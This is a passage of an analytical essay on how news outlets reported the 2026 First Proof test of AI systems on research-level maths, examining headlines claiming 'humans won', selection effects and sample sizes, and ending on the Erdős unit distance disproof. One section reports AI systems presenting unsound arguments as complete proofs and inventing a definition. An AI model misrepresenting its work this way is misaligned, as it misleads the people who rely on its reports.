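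The contrast with Nature has a similar explanation. Castelvecchi compared the systems with people who had solved every problem, so any score below ten was a shortfall. Johnson was more interested in how much of a mathematician's work AI could now do, and by that measure seven research problems is a lot. Their headlines could differ this much without either reporter misstating the results.

### Who did the heavy lifting?

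Moskowitz's article for Harvard has a judgement of the outcome in its subheading, "Humans still doing the heavy lifting", but not in its headline. The phrase does not appear again in the text.

Two parts of the article could justify it. Abouzaid stressed to Moskowitz how difficult the solutions were to referee, and Nikhil Srivastava said that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving questions, not for asking them or developing the frameworks to answer them. Srivastava did mention a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good.

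Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns who solved the ten problems. The test did not cover posing questions or inventing frameworks, so it could not show that the systems were bad at either. The subheading could also mislead someone who read no further, because it sounds as if people had helped the AI systems with the hard parts. First Proof had designed the June run to prevent such help.

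The article is harder to use because it gives no total. Moskowitz called the European harness the most successful and wrote that ChatGPT had solved "several" problems, but readers have to work out the number from a coloured chart. The article is otherwise detailed. It gives the costs of three of the systems, describes the grading, and quotes Williams as saying that a few solutions were correct and novel.

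Moskowitz quoted only Williams, Srivastava and Abouzaid, all of them editors of First Proof. This is less surprising in a university's article about its own professor's project than in a newspaper. But the organisers shaped the other news reports too, and Williams is quoted in all four. Howlett, Castelvecchi and Moskowitz quoted no problem author and no referee. The referees were anonymous, though the referee reports were online from 10 June.

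### The best proof, the absent models and the Erdős result

Neither Howlett nor Castelvecchi mentioned ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, the proof that had impressed the referees most, although Abouzaid and colleagues singled it out in the summary of results near the start of their report as a correct solution by a novel approach. Howlett's example of a successful method was the tedious strategy that the AI carried through to the end. Castelvecchi's was Problem 2, where several systems had copied from a paper without citing it. Both examples are accurate, but readers could have concluded from them that the systems only reworked what people had already done.

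Johnson and Moskowitz did report the novelty. Johnson noted that in one case a model had impressed the referees by using a different strategy from the human authors. He also quoted a statement by First Proof's editorial board that "the results show genuine capability". The board also mentioned systematic weaknesses, but its statement is more favourable to AI than either the Scientific American or the Nature headline.

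Howlett wrote that the organisers had tested only public models, and that the companies' internal systems had vastly outperformed public models in February. A careful reader could infer that stronger systems existed in June as well. But Howlett also wrote that only OpenAI and three academic groups had "agreed" to the test's stricter protocols, which sounds as if the other companies had backed out. Moskowitz wrote that the organisers had turned down offers of internal models. The two accounts give different impressions of who refused, but both may be true, because a company might offer an internal model and decline to enter a public one.

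Coverage of the Erdős result was even less consistent. Johnson discussed it in detail, while Moskowitz left it out. Howlett linked to Scientific American's earlier story about it but did not name it in the text. Castelvecchi gave it one sentence, attributing the solution to "a chatbot" made by OpenAI. Since ChatGPT was one of the four systems in the test, a reader might assume that the same product had solved the Erdős problem in May and then solved only half of First Proof's problems. Johnson avoided this confusion by calling the Erdős solver an internal model.

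Nature's page also linked to the magazine's own report on the Erdős problem, headlined "AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge — researchers are astonished". Readers who saw that headline and "Humans outperform AI" on the same page could not tell from the headlines alone how both could be true.

### How reporters had covered the February round

The idea of a contest between people and machines predated the June results. In February, The Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* described First Proof as an effort to find out where AI had achieved mastery and where human intelligence was still superior. The article appeared before the organisers released their solutions, so its headline could not have been reporting the outcome. The article relied mainly on the organisers' own preliminary trial of public models.

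The organisers had encouraged this view to some extent. Martin Hairer told The Harvard Gazette that the group wanted "to push back a bit on the narrative that 'math has been solved'", and called the idea of AI replacing mathematicians complete nonsense for now. Tamara Kolda, another of the eleven mathematicians behind the February problems, began a guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, by claiming that mathematicians were "finally calling the industry's bluff" after years of favourable publicity for AI's benchmark scores.

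Scientific American asked on 12 February whether it would soon be clear if the models had "won or lost". Two days later, within hours of the organisers releasing their solutions, Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, began by saying that "artificial intelligence is not about to replace mathematicians." The article added that it was too soon to know how many problems AI had solved without help. It cited more outside sources than the June article. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models and found the results in line with that. Barreto was somewhat disappointed, while Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were in shock.

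The verdict was more favourable by 16 March. Experts had spent a month on the submissions, and Howlett reported that AI seemed to have solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partially. The subheading now called the results "surprising", Williams was "quite impressed", and Litt said that performance had been higher than expected. Litt's two comments do not necessarily conflict, because the first was about public models and the second about all the submissions. But the article now gave readers the impression that the results were impressive rather than disappointing, although the AI systems' answers had not changed.

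Earlier reassurances continued to circulate. On 17 March, the day after Howlett's revised account, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), which still described First Proof as an experiment that had recently begun. In the article, Hairer reassured a student that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", because Hairer had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea.

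Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published in April, drew a far more dramatic conclusion from the February round. It compared AI's earlier success at the Mathematical Olympiad to entering an ambitious college programme and described First Proof as "arguably the moment they finished graduate school". An earlier feature in Nature had called AI's progress in mathematics "astoundingly fast", but said the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Nature therefore had no settled line against AI, and its June headline departed from some of its own recent coverage.

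Comparing the June score with February's results might also have made it easier to interpret. By Howlett's March count, public models had solved at most three problems in February, whereas ProofCouncil alone solved six with public models in June. This is only a rough guide to how fast the systems were improving, because the problems were different and February had no formal grading. But it is a more even comparison than one between AI and the problems' authors. Castelvecchi and Moskowitz did not mention it, and Howlett's June article said only that "peak performance continues to improve".

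## How did the story become "humans won"?

Between 14 and 21 June, news sites reported the First Proof results in at least six languages. Most of their articles appear to be based on Castelvecchi's report in Nature, some through another outlet, and none quotes a mathematician whom Nature had not already quoted. Nature's headline compared AI with people, but the news sites presented the comparison as a contest, and some gave people a score.

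### Gulf News: one article, three titles

The phrase "humans won" comes from Gulf News, a newspaper in Dubai, which gave its 17 June article three headlines. The one at the top of the text, *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers*, is close to Nature's own subheading. The main headline on the page, "AI fails to match top mathematicians in landmark research-level test", is a little sharper. The headline for links shared on social media was "AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won".

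The first two titles repeat a judgement Castelvecchi had made. The sharing headline reports an event that did not happen, since no mathematician took the test. People who scrolled past the link without opening it saw only that headline.

"World's hardest" goes further than the earlier reports too. Scientific American had called this AI's hardest maths test so far, and Castelvecchi had called it AI's "most scrupulous", referring to how carefully the organisers ran and marked it. Some of the ten problems were hard, but one had taken its authors only a few hours. Six out of ten would be a remarkable score on the world's hardest maths test, but Gulf News gave no score for any system, so its readers could not judge the results that way.

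Gulf News also attributed its conclusion to the organisers, writing that humans still had the upper hand and that this was "the verdict from First Proof". Abouzaid and colleagues gave no such verdict, and their summary of the results does not rank the systems against mathematicians. Its list of observations begins with the novel arguments that AI systems produced on Problems 3, 5 and 9, then turns to the skipped steps and missing citations. Gulf News called the results "clear" and concluded that the message was "unambiguous - the humans are still winning", but it reported only the weaknesses.

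The most serious factual mistake is Gulf News's explanation of why Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos did not take part. It said they could not enter because First Proof had required that "no human assistance could be independently verified or ruled out". That requirement makes little sense, and the systems were in fact ineligible because the public could not use them. Castelvecchi had explained that nobody could check for human help in the February round, and a few lines later that the June entrants had to be publicly available. Gulf News probably confused the two points. Its version would lead readers to think that two of the strongest systems were absent because of doubts about whether they worked alone.

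A smaller change was in how the press described AI's possible uses. Castelvecchi had reported that future rounds could help mathematicians judge how useful AI was for solving problems autonomously, checking proofs or assisting with research. Gulf News wrote that AI might tackle problems autonomously "eventually" and "in narrow domains". ProofCouncil had just solved six problems autonomously, each from a different field.

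### A perfect ten for people

The Indian news channel WION gave the humans a score, according to two articles that retold its story on 17 June: ForUA's *Штучний інтелект поступився людям у математичному тесті* (2026), in Ukrainian, and AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект уступил людям в самом строгом математическом тесте* (2026), in Russian. Both titles mean roughly that AI lost to humans in a maths test.

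ForUA linked to a WION page whose web address appears to preserve the headline. According to that headline, four AI models had failed a test "they could not cheat on", while "humans score a perfect 10". If the number at the end of the address is a timestamp, it corresponds to the afternoon of 15 June, which would mean WION reported the human score two days before Gulf News reported a human victory.

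Both retellings give the best system's score as six out of ten, then argue that human expertise is still superior on new research problems because professional mathematicians had already solved all ten. Castelvecchi's comparison relied on the same fact, but Nature never turned it into a score for humans. The humans' ten out of ten comes from how First Proof chose the problems, not from the test, because a problem that nobody had solved could not have been in the set. It also slightly overstates what humans had done, since the mathematicians who wrote Problem 3 had only partly solved it.

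WION's version also seems to have attributed a new opinion to the organisers. AOinform wrote that the project's authors saw a long way to go before AI could serve as a reliable research assistant, proof checker or problem solver, and ForUA has a shorter form of the same sentence. Castelvecchi had listed the same three uses in Nature, but there the First Proof team were explaining what future tests could measure and made no prediction about how long AI would take.

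The perfect score soon appeared elsewhere. *AI Fails Research-Level Math Test Designed To Stop Cheating* (Misra, 2026), published on the website BreezyScroll on 16 June, adds in the rest of its headline that human mathematicians "Solve Every Problem". The middle of the article contains a suggestion to "consider adding a comparison chart" with each team's score next to "the human benchmark of 10 out of 10", although First Proof had set no human benchmark. It looks like a note to an editor, or a suggestion from a writing tool, that nobody deleted.

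Misra did qualify the conclusion, answering "Not at all" to whether the test means that AI is bad at mathematics and "not consistently" to whether AI can independently create new mathematical knowledge. Inshorts' *AI struggles to solve novel research-level math problems* (2026), a digest of about sixty words from an Indian news app, dropped the second qualification the same day. It refers readers to BreezyScroll for more and presents as a finding of the study that AI "still lacks the genuine creative reasoning required for original mathematical discovery". This is close to the opposite of what the organisers found, since the First Proof report describes ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 5 as novel.

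The human score also reached a specialist audience. On 15 June, the mathematics blog Aperiodical (2026) summed up the results in one sentence in its news feed, ending with "AI showed some progress, humans solved all problems". Mathematicians could probably guess that these humans were the people who had set the problems, but readers of a general news app would have had more trouble.

### "Not as good", "defeated" and "failed"

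The earliest retelling, and one of the most faithful, was Wang (2026), *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* ("Results of the strictest maths test are out"), published in the newspaper China Science Daily on 14 June. According to the rest of the headline, AI is not as good as humans. Wang credited Nature, gave the score of six, explained the public-availability rule correctly and kept most of the quotations, including Lauren Williams's caution that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder than the others.

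Wang wrote that four problems had defeated every system, but the correct number, given in Nature's article, is three. Wang may have subtracted the best system's six from ten. In that case the fourth problem is Problem 6, which UCLA's harness and ChatGPT had both solved. Because of the error, Wang's readers could not work out that the four systems had solved seven problems between them. Castelvecchi had not mentioned this either, but Nature's readers could infer it from the three unsolved problems. About seven hours later, Wang's headline and opening reappeared on Sina, one of China's largest web portals, as *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (2026).

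Al Bayan, an Arabic-language newspaper in Dubai, ran the headline *علماء الرياضيات «يهزمون» الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which means "Mathematicians 'defeat' artificial intelligence". The quotation marks around the verb suggest the editors did not mean it quite literally. The article is a few sentences long and gives neither a score nor the names of the four systems. It includes a claim that is not in Nature, that AI models lack mathematical intuition. This may be a loose version of Johannes Schmitt's comment that the systems had sometimes missed one unexpected idea, but Schmitt was describing particular failures, and a general lack of intuition is hard to reconcile with the proof of Problem 5.

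*Intelligenza Artificiale bocciata in matematica* (Vinciguerra, 2026), published on the Italian news site Blitz quotidiano on 21 June, says in its headline that AI was "bocciata", the word for a pupil who fails. The headline also gives the score as six out of ten, which is the pass mark in Italian schools. First Proof had set no pass mark for the test as a whole, so AI could not have failed it. Vinciguerra's opening sentence says that humans had beaten AI and that no model had answered all ten questions correctly, which treats a perfect score as the standard.

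The rest of Vinciguerra's article is mostly accurate, but it wrongly says that the public-availability rule left OpenAI as the only big company in the test. Google and Anthropic also had public models that met the rule.

The table lists the retellings by date, with the headlines in English.

| Date | Outlet | Headline | Stated source | Score for the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | China Science Daily (Wang) | Results of the strictest maths test are out: AI is not as good as humans | Nature | 6 out of 10 |
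| 16 June | BreezyScroll (Misra) | AI Fails Research-Level Math Test … While Human Mathematicians Solve Every Problem | None | 6 out of 10, against 10 for humans |
| 16 June | Inshorts | AI struggles to solve novel research-level math problems | BreezyScroll | 6 out of 10, against 10 for humans |
| 17 June | ForUA | AI lost out to humans in a maths test | WION | 6 out of 10 |
| 17 June | Gulf News | AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won (when shared) | Nature, for one point | None |
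| 17 June | AOinform | AI lost out to humans in the strictest maths test | WION | 6 out of 10 |
| 18 June | Al Bayan | Mathematicians "defeat" AI | Russia Today | None |
| 21 June | Blitz quotidiano (Vinciguerra) | AI fails maths: the test is too hard, it answers only six times out of 10 | Nature | 6 out of 10 |

### Who borrowed from whom?

The sources named in the coverage show part of how the story spread. Wang and Vinciguerra worked from Nature; ForUA and AOinform worked from WION; Al Bayan worked from Russia Today; and Inshorts worked from BreezyScroll.

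Gulf News credited Nature with only one point, that earlier benchmarks had often been criticized for using problems the models might have seen in training. Castelvecchi's article does not contain that point. Elsewhere, Gulf News followed the article closely without credit. Both describe the test as the "first of its kind to satisfy three key conditions" and list the same three.

The evidence for the other links is indirect, and the best of it is shared mistakes. Wang and Misra repeated Castelvecchi's error that ten researchers had each provided a problem. Al Bayan also reported that ten researchers proposed the problems, so the Russia Today report it relied on probably came from Nature as well. Wang, Misra and Vinciguerra also ranked UCLA above OpenAI, as Castelvecchi had, although the official count of passes does not support that ranking. Vinciguerra put ChatGPT's third place in a subheading.

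Misra may also have seen WION's story, which seems to have come out a day earlier. Both headlines combine a failed test, cheating and a full score for humans, none of which is in Nature. But Misra named no news source, and Misra's article mentions the ranking and the absence of Aletheia and Mythos, which are missing from both retellings of WION's story. Misra could have taken these details from Nature or from a fuller version of WION's story.

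Although AOinform's article appeared about twelve hours after ForUA's and matches it almost sentence for sentence, AOinform must have had a source other than ForUA, most likely WION's article itself. AOinform explained the term "harness" and remarked that the models could not cheat, and ForUA's text has neither.

### What the retellings left out

None of the articles in the table mentions that the four systems solved seven problems between them, or that ProofCouncil found a new proof for Problem 5. Nature's article also left out the proof, but it linked to First Proof's results page, where a writer could have found both facts in a few minutes.

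They also left out Kevin Barreto's wish to see the laboratories' internal models tested, which was the clearest sign in Nature's article that the test had not covered the best AI. Gulf News and Misra named both Aletheia and Mythos as absent, though Gulf News gave the wrong reason. Wang named only Aletheia. ForUA, AOinform and Vinciguerra mentioned the rule but did not name any system it excluded. Inshorts and Al Bayan left the subject out. Only Gulf News mentioned that OpenAI had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős the month before.

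A digest that seems to have drawn on a different newspaper, Particle News' *AI produces passing solutions for seven of ten unpublished math problems*, has no winner or loser. It was online by 21 June and was probably based on Johnson's article in the Washington Post, since both give a total of seven, describe mathematicians grading at Harvard and divide the answers into flawless, fixable and wrong. The people who wrote these short items had little time and apparently relied on one or two earlier articles, so they repeated whatever comparison those articles had made. If Nature had led with the six problems that AI solved, most of the headlines in the table would probably have been about those six too.

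## Does the test show that humans beat AI?

The test does not show that humans beat AI. No mathematician took it, so there is no human score to compare with ProofCouncil's six out of ten. The ten out of ten credited to humans follows from how First Proof chose the problems. The results do support the narrower claim that specialists had solved some problems on which all four AI systems failed.

### Why people scored ten out of ten

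First Proof included only problems that mathematicians had already solved, so every problem was bound to count as a human success. Humans would have got the "perfect 10" in WION's headline no matter how many other problems the same mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy wrote in their statement for First Proof that they worked on the question behind Problem 6, the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, over the summer of 2020 and could prove only a special case. They returned to it in autumn 2023 and realised that they could prove a stronger result. If First Proof had run its test in 2021, they would have had a summer of work and no solution, but this would not have counted against people because the problem would not have been in the test.

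Abouzaid and colleagues also sent each human solution to an expert referee before the test, and some authors revised their work in response. The AI systems had one attempt each. The April screening had already removed problems that were too easy for AI. The organisers had good reasons for all of this, since they wanted correct solutions and problems that were new to AI. But as a result, people had already scored ten on the final set when the test began, and the April models had scored zero.

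The choice of questions can decide the result. Suppose mathematicians can solve 40 out of 100 research questions and AI can also solve 40, with 20 in common, so neither is better overall. If a test used ten questions drawn at random from the mathematicians' 40, mathematicians would score ten and AI about five. If the ten came from AI's 40, the scores would be reversed. If they came from the 20 that only AI can solve, mathematicians would score zero, and a newspaper that treated this test as Gulf News treated First Proof would report that AI won ten to nil.

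FrontierMath has something close to this last test, an "Open Problems" section of 14 problems that nobody had solved when its makers chose them. Some have since been solved, and the makers removed them, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). People start with zero on such a set and stay at zero if the makers remove each problem as soon as someone solves it, so their score doesn't show that they are bad at mathematics.

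### Months for one problem, a day for ten

The authors worked on questions they had chosen themselves, in fields they knew well, for as long as they needed. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti began discussing Problem 5 in October 2025 and had a proof by January. The proof took them four to five weeks of work in total, on top of several years of earlier work by two of them. Mattingly wrote that it also took the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the proof and others knew how to obtain the necessary estimates.

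Each AI system had up to 24 hours for ten problems in ten fields. ChatGPT's nine timed answers took 5.8 hours in total, or about 39 minutes each. A mathematician seeing all ten problems for the first time, with one day to solve them, would probably do very badly and might spend most of the day learning what the statements meant.

In other ways the AI systems had an easier task. They received a finished statement, whereas the authors first had to work out what to prove. Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10 stated the true result and required only a proof. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors started on Problem 7 without knowing what was true. They spent two or three hours trying to show that their space had a property it lacked, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

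The systems could also use as many tokens as their teams were willing to pay for, and token use is hard to convert into hours of human work.

### Hard for people, easy for AI

Before the test, the authors wrote down how difficult they thought their problems were. The table shows their estimates next to the number of AI systems that passed.

| Problem | The authors' estimate | Systems that passed |
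|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several days | 3 |
| 2 | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows Schwartz's 2025 proof, perhaps years for anyone else | 3 |
| 3 | Hard to judge, but "a nice note" rather than a breakthrough | 1 |
| 4 | About two weeks, at a third of Guth's working time | 0 |
| 5 | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 | Four to five months | 2 (of 3 that answered) |
| 7 | A few hours | 4 |
| 8 | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
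| 9 | Not too long a proof, once you know the trick | 3 |
| 10 | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student in the field | 0 |

Problem 6 took people the longest, though the months Greene and McCoy spent on it include their work on the wider conjecture, so the proof alone may have taken less time. Yet both UCLA's harness and ChatGPT gave essentially flawless proofs, and ChatGPT's cost $11. Problem 4 took Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days, but Abouzaid and colleagues say AI failed most completely on it.

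Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote Problem 8, also predicted how AI would do. They gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer was yes and constructing the right map, and a 40–50% chance of properly verifying that the map worked. ProofCouncil's answer does seem to have failed at the verification, the part they expected to be harder. But no system passed the problem, which they considered "an interesting technical proposition".

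One reason for the mismatch is that a problem's difficulty depends on what the solver has read. Schwartz worked on and off for about four years on the 2025 proof, and thought Problem 2 could take someone years without it. With the proof in hand, a good graduate student might solve the problem fairly quickly. A referee remarked that an expert who knew the right papers could solve Problem 1 in a few hours, although the people who posed it had needed several days. AI systems can find and adapt almost any published paper, so they have the relevant work available much more often than people do.

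The contributors had wondered about this in the spring. Gilbert describes their unease about being associated with the test and asks what it would mean if a professor called a problem "a two-hint homework problem" and no AI could solve it.

But ten problems are too few to show that human and AI difficulty are unrelated, and a larger study found that problems that are harder for humans are often harder for AI too. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analyzed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that combine mathematics and programming. (Schmitt was also a member of the ProofCouncil team.) They measured human difficulty by the five fastest recorded solving times. The models failed more often on problems that had taken these people longer. The best models in their April data had about a 50% chance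 of solving problems that took the fastest people roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

If that relationship held for research proofs, the AI systems should have had almost no chance on Problem 6. But Project Euler answers are single numbers, and its solvers race one another, so human solving times probably mean something different there.

Holmes and Schmitt also tested an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that AI's search for a proof becomes less efficient than a person's as problems get harder. They assumed that the tokens a model needs per correct answer grow like the human solving time raised to some power *b*. If Gowers is right, *b* should be above 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.644, so the model needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens for a problem that took people ten times as long. The calculation covers only problems that a model solved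 at least half the time, so AI could still fall behind on the problems it usually fails. But the result doesn't support the idea that people have a growing advantage on harder problems in general.

### The best case for the headlines

The headlines had a real basis, because specialists had correctly proved Problems 4, 8 and 10 and none of the four systems did. Problem 4 needed an unusual idea, but the people who wrote Problems 8 and 10 thought a good graduate student could solve them. So the systems' failures were not limited to problems that called for one of the world's best mathematicians.

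People also seem to have been better at telling when they had a proof. ChatGPT presented unsound arguments as complete proofs on Problems 3, 4 and 5. Momus solved an easy case of Problem 6, then relied on an unjustified claim to conclude that it had solved the whole problem. On Problem 10 it made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates the concept's definition in the setting the problem required. If a mathematician did this regularly, others would soon stop reading their proofs. First Proof introduced negative marks in its October round to give systems a reason to leave an answer blank.

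I would be cautious about how far this shows that people are more reliable, though.

The authors submitted only finished work, so the test has no record of any false proof that they believed before finding the mistake. The AI systems were also not always overconfident. ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness each described at least one of its failed answers as incomplete.

The evidence supports the claim that, by the end of May 2026, specialists had proved at least three results that four systems built on publicly available models could not prove in a single 24-hour run. This is close to Castelvecchi's subheading in Nature, that AI systems "still fall short of top human expertise", as long as "top human expertise" means the combined knowledge of all seventeen contributors. The comparable figure for AI is then the seven problems that the four systems solved between them, not the six that ProofCouncil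 solved. If the comparison is between individuals, each contributor is known to have solved one of the ten problems, so ProofCouncil "beat" each of them by six to one, but a headline saying so would also be misleading.

Even the narrower claim shows only that people could do some things that these systems could not. It cannot show that the reverse is less common, because the test could not include problems that AI could solve and people could not.

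### Is six or seven out of ten a C–?

On a scale that many American colleges use, 70% is a C– and 60% is a D–. The grade in Howlett's headline therefore matches a score of seven out of ten. That is the four systems' combined score, and it would also be ProofCouncil's score if it got credit for Problem 6. ProofCouncil's official score of six would be a D–, and ChatGPT's five would be an F.

But a percentage is a meaningful grade only if the exam is suitably difficult. In a course, the teacher sets questions on material the students have studied and expects a well-prepared student to answer most of them. The other students' results show whether the exam was too hard. First Proof had no syllabus and no class to compare results with. It also screened its problems against AI models in advance, a little like a teacher trying out questions on last year's students and keeping only those that nobody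 could answer.

Partial credit is another difficulty. Most teachers would give some marks for ProofCouncil's progress on Problem 4 and its correct approach to Problem 10, but First Proof counted both attempts as failures. Teachers might also take marks off for the missing citations on Problem 2.

Johnson used the same comparison in the Washington Post, describing the test as a problem set and AI as the student. This makes the event easy to picture but also suggests that the systems resemble a mediocre student with a patchy grasp of most topics. ProofCouncil instead gave a new and essentially flawless proof on Problem 5 and failed on a problem meant for graduate students. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing humanity's last exam* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading", because a high score does not mean that a machine has become more like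 a person. By the same reasoning, a low score does not mean that it resembles a weak student.

### How little ten problems can settle

Even without any comparison to people, six out of ten is a rough measure of what ProofCouncil can do. A different ten problems might easily have produced a four or an eight. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a small sample, puts the limits at

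(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of problems solved, *n* is the number of problems and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, this gives about 31% to 83%. In terms of letter grades, that is anything from an F to a B. Seven out of ten gives 40% to 89%, and ChatGPT's five gives 24% to 76%, so the test says little about which of the two systems is better.

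These intervals assume that the ten problems are independent random draws from a large pool of similar ones, but the editors balanced fields and difficulty and had already screened out some problems. At best, the interval describes how ProofCouncil would do on other problems First Proof might choose in the same way, not on research mathematics as a whole. It also assumes the referees' verdicts are correct and counts the server error on Problem 6 as a failure.

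Even if people had earned their ten in a fair test, the gap between ten and six would be weak evidence. They would have beaten ProofCouncil on four problems and tied on six. Two equally good sides would each have an even chance of winning any problem on which they differed, so one of them would win all four about one time in eight.

Narrowing the interval would take many more problems. First Proof would need roughly 90 problems to measure a success rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points. At three referees per problem, it would also need about 270 referees. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* lists First Proof's small scale and manual grading among its limitations.

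Running each system more often would help less. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) ran AI models 100 times on each of 25 problems, many of which had taken their authors weeks. This shows fairly precisely how often a model solves those problems, but 25 is still a small sample of mathematics. Every model scored below 10%, two months before ProofCouncil scored 60%. The models and the marking were different, but such a large gap between two tests of "research-level" mathematics suggests that the score depends heavily on the choice of problems.

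### When people and AI answer the same questions

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for students under 20, allows a much more direct comparison. In July 2025, AI models from Google and OpenAI tried the same six problems as 641 students. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, while five students got full marks. The news agency AFP reported this as a human win in a story that Free Malaysia Today published as *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

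Unlike the First Proof headlines, this one described a real comparison, since people and AI had answered the same questions and some of the people had scored higher. But "humans" here meant a small number of exceptional teenagers. Both models reached the gold-medal standard, which only about 10% of the contestants did. A percentage also means little without other people's results. The score of 35 out of 42 that earned gold at the Olympiad is 83%, which would be a B in many American courses.

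The conditions were not identical even there. The organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. First Proof's June test was better on this point because First Proof ran the systems itself.

A year later, GMA News ran another AFP story about the contest, this time headlined *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as did seven of the 666 contestants. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to four other leading models, and all four also got the full 42 points. Because the Olympiad has human results every year, readers could see that AI had gone from trailing the best students to matching them. In First Proof, by contrast, the human score will be ten out of ten in every round, however well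 AI does.

### What a fair human baseline would need

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, lists what readers need to know about a human comparison, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any important differences from the AI test. Under this standard, a report on First Proof would have to say that the organisers chose the humans in the headlines because they had already solved the problems.

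*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of newly written mathematics questions, included a human baseline. Twenty-five people in five teams, ranging from Olympiad medallists and undergraduates to researchers with PhDs, were given 79 questions. Together the teams answered 50.6% correctly, which would be an F on the scale that gives First Proof's seven a C–. The participants were not specialists in every question's field, and *Soohak* requires final answers rather than proofs, but the result gives some idea of how skilled people do on hard questions that somebody else has chosen.

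A human baseline for First Proof would need specialists who had not seen the problems. They would get the same statements as the AI systems, with access to the literature but not to AI, and both the specialists and the AI systems could leave problems blank. The referees would grade all the solutions together, without knowing which came from people. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that an ideal baseline would time a fixed panel of qualified solvers on every task. Researchers could then report how many problems people solve in a day, a week or a month, instead of choosing one time limit that suits either people or machines.

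This would be expensive. Having three specialists spend two weeks on each of ten problems would take 60 weeks of expert time, compared with $3,186 in model costs for ProofCouncil. Two weeks would also be too short for a problem like Greene and McCoy's.

The selection problem would remain, because the set would still contain only questions that someone had answered. First Proof could avoid this by collecting questions before anyone has solved them. Mathematicians could register a question on the day they start work on it, and First Proof could give it to the AI systems at the same time and compare progress some months later. Some questions would go unsolved, and referees would have no human solution to help them check an AI's proof. But the test could then include problems that AI solves and people do not.

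## How does the result fit with AI solving old open problems?

AI had already solved one famous open problem when First Proof ran its test. On 20 May 2026, three weeks before First Proof published its results, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. AI settled two more well-known conjectures in July. These results are compatible with a score of six out of ten, because they show that AI can sometimes solve a very hard problem, whereas First Proof measured how many of ten problems, chosen by somebody else, four particular systems could solve.

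### The unit distance problem

Suppose you draw nine dots on a sheet of paper and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly an inch apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that a straight line of dots gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős asked how fast the maximum number of such pairs grows as the number of dots, *n*, increases.

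Erdős also found an arrangement that beats the simple grid, by using a longer distance. In a large grid with spacing 1, a dot away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If you shrink the grid until that distance is one inch, you get almost 8*n* pairs. In bigger grids, some distances occur between even more pairs, and the best choice gives about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. Since log log *n* keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* increases.

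Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls to 1 for every arrangement, which would mean that none does much better than a grid. Most experts agreed, but nobody could prove it. The best upper limit, *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, dates from 1984.

The problem was well known. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the reactions of nine mathematicians. In it, Noga Alon of Princeton says he believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, put it on a top-ten list on 16 April, partly to correct the impression that all of these problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

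OpenAI's model proved Erdős wrong. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large numbers *n* for which some arrangement of *n* dots has at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose dots can be treated as Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which each number corresponds to a point with many complex coordinates. It needed systems with very many numbers that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. If two points differ by one of these numbers, they stay exactly 1 apart when you drop all but one coordinate, which flattens the arrangement onto the plane.

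With *f* coordinates, the arrangement has at most *A<sup>f</sup>* dots and at least about *B<sup>f</sup>* pairs, where *B* is larger than *A*. The exponent is then at least log *B*/log *A*, which is above 1 and doesn't depend on *f*. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable systems, but nobody had successfully used them on this problem.

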